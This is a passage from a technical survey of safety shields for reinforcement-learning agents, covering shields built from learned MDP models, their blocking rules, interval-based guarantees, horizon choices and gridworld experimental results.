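Coshy gives statistical evidence instead. Brorholt and colleagues ran a trained agent under the bouncing-ball shield and observed no violation in 10,000 two-minute runs. This implies, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.053% of such runs are unsafe. Their summary table gives a weaker bound, at least 99.47% safe, which would follow from 1,000 runs rather than the reported 10,000. Both bounds apply only to the agent they tested in the simulated environment. A different agent might visit cells where the sampling missed something, whereas the proof behind a timed shield covers every agent.

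## Shields built from a learned model, 2022 to 2026

Some of the shields described so far need a model of the environment, which someone has to supply. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, including Bloem and Larsen, instead build the model from the agent's own experience. They use automata learning, which infers a state machine from the recorded behaviour of a system whose inner workings are unknown. The state machine they learn is an MDP, and the shield is a pre-shield.

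### The loop

Training begins with no data. The first model has a single state, to which every action leads back, so the first shield permits everything. Three steps then repeat:

1. The agent trains for a fixed number of episodes under the current shield. Each episode leaves a trace, the sequence of states, actions and rewards.
2. An algorithm called IOAlergia learns a new MDP from all the traces so far.
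3. A shield computed from this MDP and the safety rule replaces the old one.

Before the second step, the program discards the rewards and applies a safety abstraction, a function that keeps only the safety-relevant part of each state. The designer has to write it by hand. In the experiments, the agent moves around a grid with pits and knows its coordinates. The abstraction replaces the coordinates with the tile's terrain and the directions of any adjacent pits. A tile of terrain c with a pit to its right becomes (c, {pit right}) wherever it is on the grid, so data collected near one pit can help the shield near another.

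The method therefore still needs some human modelling. The abstraction already encodes where the neighbouring pits are, so the method mainly has to learn what each move does and how often the agent slips. If the designer had left the terrain out of the abstraction, slippery and dry tiles would look alike.

### How IOAlergia builds the model

IOAlergia first arranges the traces in a tree. Traces share a branch until their observations or actions differ, and each edge records how many traces passed along it. Dividing these counts by their totals would give an MDP, but it would have no loops and could only reproduce the recorded episodes.

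The algorithm therefore merges nodes whose futures look alike. Suppose two nodes both have the observation (c, {pit right}), and moving up ended in the pit in 4 of 40 tries at the first node and 7 of 60 at the second. If statistical tests find no significant difference here or further down the two branches, the nodes become one state with a risk of 11 in 100. If the second count had been 45 of 60, the nodes would stay separate. After merging, the algorithm turns the counts into probabilities.

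Merging lets the model generalise from a limited number of episodes. It can also cause errors, because the algorithm treats nodes as similar unless it finds a difference in the data. When each node has only a few visits, the tests can easily miss a real difference, and the algorithm may then merge a dangerous situation with a harmless one.

In the finished model, the possible outcomes of an action in a given state all have different observations. Each new observation therefore determines the next state, so the shield can track the model's current state while the agent acts.

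### Which actions the shield blocks

For each action a in state s, the shield needs val(s, a, h). This is the highest probability of staying safe over the next h steps if the agent takes a now and then acts as safely as possible. The number h is the horizon. The value for the best available action is optval(s, h), and the shield blocks a if

val(s, a, h) < λ · optval(s, h)

where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Tappler and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

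The rule always leaves the agent at least one action because it compares each action with the best one. But it limits risk only relative to that best action. If the best action is 50% safe, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the rule allows an action that is 48% safe.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the agent can always wait safely, or take a shortcut that has a 5% chance of ending in a pit and otherwise leaves it able to wait again. The shortcut is 95% safe, so the shield permits it every time. An agent that takes 20 such shortcuts has about a 64% chance of falling into a pit, even if the model is exactly right.

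Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study a close variant of this rule that compares probabilities of violation instead of probabilities of staying safe. They show that this variant does not guarantee any overall level of safety. They also prove that, if the specification allows some risk, no shield can make every policy safe while leaving every already safe policy unchanged.

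Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the specification allows a fatal outcome with a probability of at most 0.5. A policy satisfies the specification if it takes the fatal action in only one room, but not if it does so in both. When the agent tries the fatal action in the first room, the shield cannot determine which kind of policy the agent is following, because it never observes what the agent would have done in the second. It must therefore either block some safe policies or allow an unsafe one.

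A designer can still have the safety guarantee by accepting a less permissive shield. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices the agent has tried to make, as long as the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. This requires a correct model, which the 2022 method does not have.

### Actions the agent has never tried

The traces contain no information about actions that the agent has not yet tried in a given state. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that such an action leaves the agent in the same state, so it counts as harmless and the agent can explore freely. For the final shield, they propose assuming instead that every untried action leads to a violation. Co-author Edi Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), specifies that this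 stricter shield is for deployment, when blocking unexplored behaviour may be desirable.

The agent therefore has to fall into some pits before the shield can prevent further falls. Tappler and colleagues concede that their method cannot enforce absolute safety. They aim for fewer violations during training.

### The gridworld experiments

They tested the method on 24 gridworlds with slippery tiles, in three designs with eight sizes each. In the zigzag worlds, the straight route to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The slippery-shortcut worlds have short, risky routes and longer, safer ones. In the wall worlds, walls and pits block the shortest paths, and fewer tiles are slippery.

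The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-term reward of each action in each position. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit and lost half a point per step. Some worlds also had intermediate goals worth 20 points. The shield had a horizon of two steps, and the program rebuilt it after every 1,000 episodes. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, and Tappler and colleagues repeated every experiment 30 times.

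| Worlds | Result with a learned shield, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Zigzag 1 to 3 | Almost no difference |
| Zigzag 4 to 8 | Better on average, but with more variation between runs |
| Slippery shortcuts, all sizes | Almost no difference |
| Wall 1 to 3 | Almost no difference |
| Wall 4 to 8 | Better, with fewer violations |

In Zigzag 4, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents after about twice as many. The shielded agents then improved more slowly, taking another 3,000 episodes to reach the goal more consistently, compared with 1,000 for the unshielded agents. In Zigzag 8, the number of violations still varied widely between shielded runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that inaccurate models caused this.

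The shield helped most clearly in Wall 8, the largest wall world. Shielded agents in all 30 runs reached the goal reliably after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not reach it consistently after 30,000. Long routes make rewards rare, and a fall ends the episode, so preventing falls also gives the agent more chances to find the goal.

In the slippery-shortcut worlds, agents without a shield found safe routes just as quickly as agents with one. Tappler and colleagues think this may be because the pits are further from the best routes.

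For the wall worlds only, they also compared the number of states in the final learned model with the number of tiles in the grid. In the three smallest worlds, the model had slightly more states than the grid had tiles, and the shield didn't help. In the five larger worlds, the model had fewer states than the grid had tiles, and the shield helped more as the difference grew.

A learned model can have more states than its world because the abstraction makes different tiles look the same, and the algorithm needs extra states to distinguish them by what happened earlier. In a large world with repeated features, merging removes more states than this adds. That could plausibly explain the pattern, but larger worlds are also harder for an unshielded agent, which has more opportunities to fall before it first reaches the goal. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

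### Two other ways to learn a shield's model

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), Pranger, Bloem and colleagues had already updated a shield's model while the system was running. They assumed that the MDP's graph (which states can follow which) was known and estimated only the probabilities. Older observations lose weight with each update, so the model can track a changing environment.

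Their shield improves performance rather than preventing safety violations. It overrides a traffic-light controller when the benefit of balancing the queues outweighs the penalty for intervening. In one simulation, the traffic at a junction shifted until 65% of the cars arrived on the east-to-west road. The shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with a controller that changed the lights every 20 seconds.

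In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) also learn the structure, but their model is a deterministic machine without probabilities. They treat chance as an opponent's moves, as in the safety games behind the first shields for learning agents. Tappler and colleagues describe this approach, less precisely, as assuming a deterministic environment.

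They also handle sparse data differently. The standard RPNI learning algorithm merges two situations unless it finds a counterexample, which often made safe actions look unsafe early in training. Their variant merges them only if it finds a long enough stretch of matching behaviour. Like Tappler and colleagues, they permit untried actions. They report significantly fewer undesired events during training.

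### Too few samples

The probabilities in the 2022 model are point estimates, single values with no margin for sampling error. If an action has a 5% chance of leading into a pit, ten tries will produce no falls about 60% of the time, and the estimated risk will then be zero. A 95% confidence interval for the same data would run from zero to about 31%, and a cautious shield could use the upper end.

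In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compared shields based on point estimates with shields based on intervals. They used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, and drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The interval shields met the required level of safety. With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shields often missed it, although the agents earned high rewards.

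The interval shields have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With a chosen confidence, 95% in these experiments, the intervals contain all the true probabilities. When they do, every policy the shield permits meets the safety target. The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. Each choice must divide the remaining budget among the possible next states so that the expected budget after the step doesn't exceed the budget before it, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. This prevents small risks from adding up as they can under the 2022 rule.

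With few samples, interval shields were cautious, and the agents under them earned less reward. In the slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the target.

The guarantee also requires prior knowledge of either the graph or a minimum probability for every transition that can occur, because no finite sample can prove that a transition is impossible. If that minimum is 5%, for example, 72 identical outcomes in a row are enough to rule out any other outcome at the confidence level used above. Reaching that confidence for every transition in a model at once takes more samples.

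These results do not measure the 2022 method directly, because the point-estimate shields in the comparison follow a different blocking rule. Each evaluation also used only 15 episodes. A simulator supplied samples for every action in every state, whereas the gridworld agents collected data only in the states they visited. This probably makes the problem worse for the 2022 method, since some of its estimates will be based on very few tries. Adding intervals to IOAlergia would not by itself give the same guarantee, because the proof assumes the model's states are known, while IOAlergia infers them and may merge the wrong ones.

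### Learning probabilities during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use intervals in a loop much like the one in the 2022 paper, which Larsen also co-authored. They assume a known graph and learn the probabilities while the agent trains. Their shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the whole horizon with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

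In most of their five tasks, the agents had about as many accidents during training as agents with a shield computed from the true probabilities. But caution about unfamiliar states did not always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, their default shield left 8.3% of episodes unsafe, compared with 7.3% for agents without a shield. The agent had found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data about it. Better routes looked riskier because their intervals were still wide, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre route.

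To reduce this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent's random exploratory moves, 5% of all steps, ignore the shield. In two of the tasks, agents that had to explore within the shield missed more promising routes. The 2022 method keeps exploration within the shield but treats untried actions as harmless, so the agent tries each action at least once. If a few unlucky falls then make an action look too dangerous, the agent may never collect the data to correct that estimate.

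### How far ahead the shield looks

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the horizon, which mattered most in two tasks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. In "gravity", the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in.

| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
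|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads task, agents shielded with horizons of up to 75 steps had 40.1% unsafe episodes, the same as agents with no shield. The only decision that matters comes at the start, and these horizons do not cover enough of the danger to rule out the risky road. The horizon made little difference in the other three tasks, one of which, the aircraft task, ends after only 20 steps.

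This helps in judging the two-step horizon of 2022, although the blocking rules differ. Two steps may be enough in a gridworld where the danger is a pit next to the agent, but not where the agent can enter a long corridor with no safe way out. The shield would allow the first step into the corridor and then have only bad options to compare. More data would not fix this, because even with a perfect model the shield would still look only two steps ahead.

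### The proposal to learn timed models

Tappler and colleagues suggest that future work could learn timed automata, the state machines with clocks on which the 2020 shields rely. This would extend learned shields to systems whose behaviour depends on time. Tappler, Larsen, Bernhard Aichernig and Florian Lorber had already published one algorithm for learning timed automata in 2019.

Such a learner would need time-stamped traces, and would have to infer the clock conditions and resets as well as the states. Sampling error would affect the timing too. If the shortest green phase in the recorded data lasted 6.2 seconds, the true minimum might be 6 seconds or 5. The 2020 shields guard against the worst case their rules allow, but a shield built from recorded times could miss a case that had not yet occurred.
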